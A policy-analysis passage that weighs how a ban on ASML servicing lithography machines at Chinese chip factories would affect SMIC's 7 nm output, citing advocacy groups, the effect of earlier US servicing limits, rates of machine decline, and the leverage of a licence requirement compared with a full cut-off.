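FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports a servicing ban, argues that the bill could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. CNAS, which also supports a ban, expects significant deterioration within one year.

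American toolmakers stopped maintaining their machines at China's advanced factories in October 2022, but SMIC still went on to produce 7 nm chips in large numbers. It must have kept many American machines running without their makers' help, or replaced them with Japanese and Chinese ones. This partial test is a reason to doubt that ending ASML's servicing would quickly halt production at the factories.

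Lithography machines would be harder to keep running. No other company can supply a replacement for the best of them, and the light source and lenses need parts that few firms make. But factories would have several months' warning to stock parts and train staff, and some already use independent engineers. They could also strip some machines for parts to repair others.

The speed of decline matters. By a rough calculation, 200 machines would still do the work of about 100 after three years if they lost 20% of their combined capacity each year, but only 25 if they lost 50% a year. On the figures used earlier, about 30 machines could print all the 7 nm wafers that SMIC was forecast to make in 2026. So if Chinese factories could move their best machines to advanced chips, only the faster decline would reduce 7 nm output within three years, and makers of older chips would suffer first.

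Multipatterning, however, requires such precision that a worn machine may become useless for AI chips while it is still good enough for car chips. A servicing ban would therefore probably lower yields and raise costs at the advanced factories first, perhaps within a year or two, and leave machines idle only later.

A licence requirement without automatic denial, as in the main clause of the House substitute, would reduce Chinese output less than a complete cut-off but would keep more leverage. Officials could approve maintenance for factories that make only older chips and withdraw it from any that don't, and the visiting engineers would see some of what each factory was making. After a complete cut-off, a Chinese factory would have nothing more to lose by using its ASML machines however the state wants.
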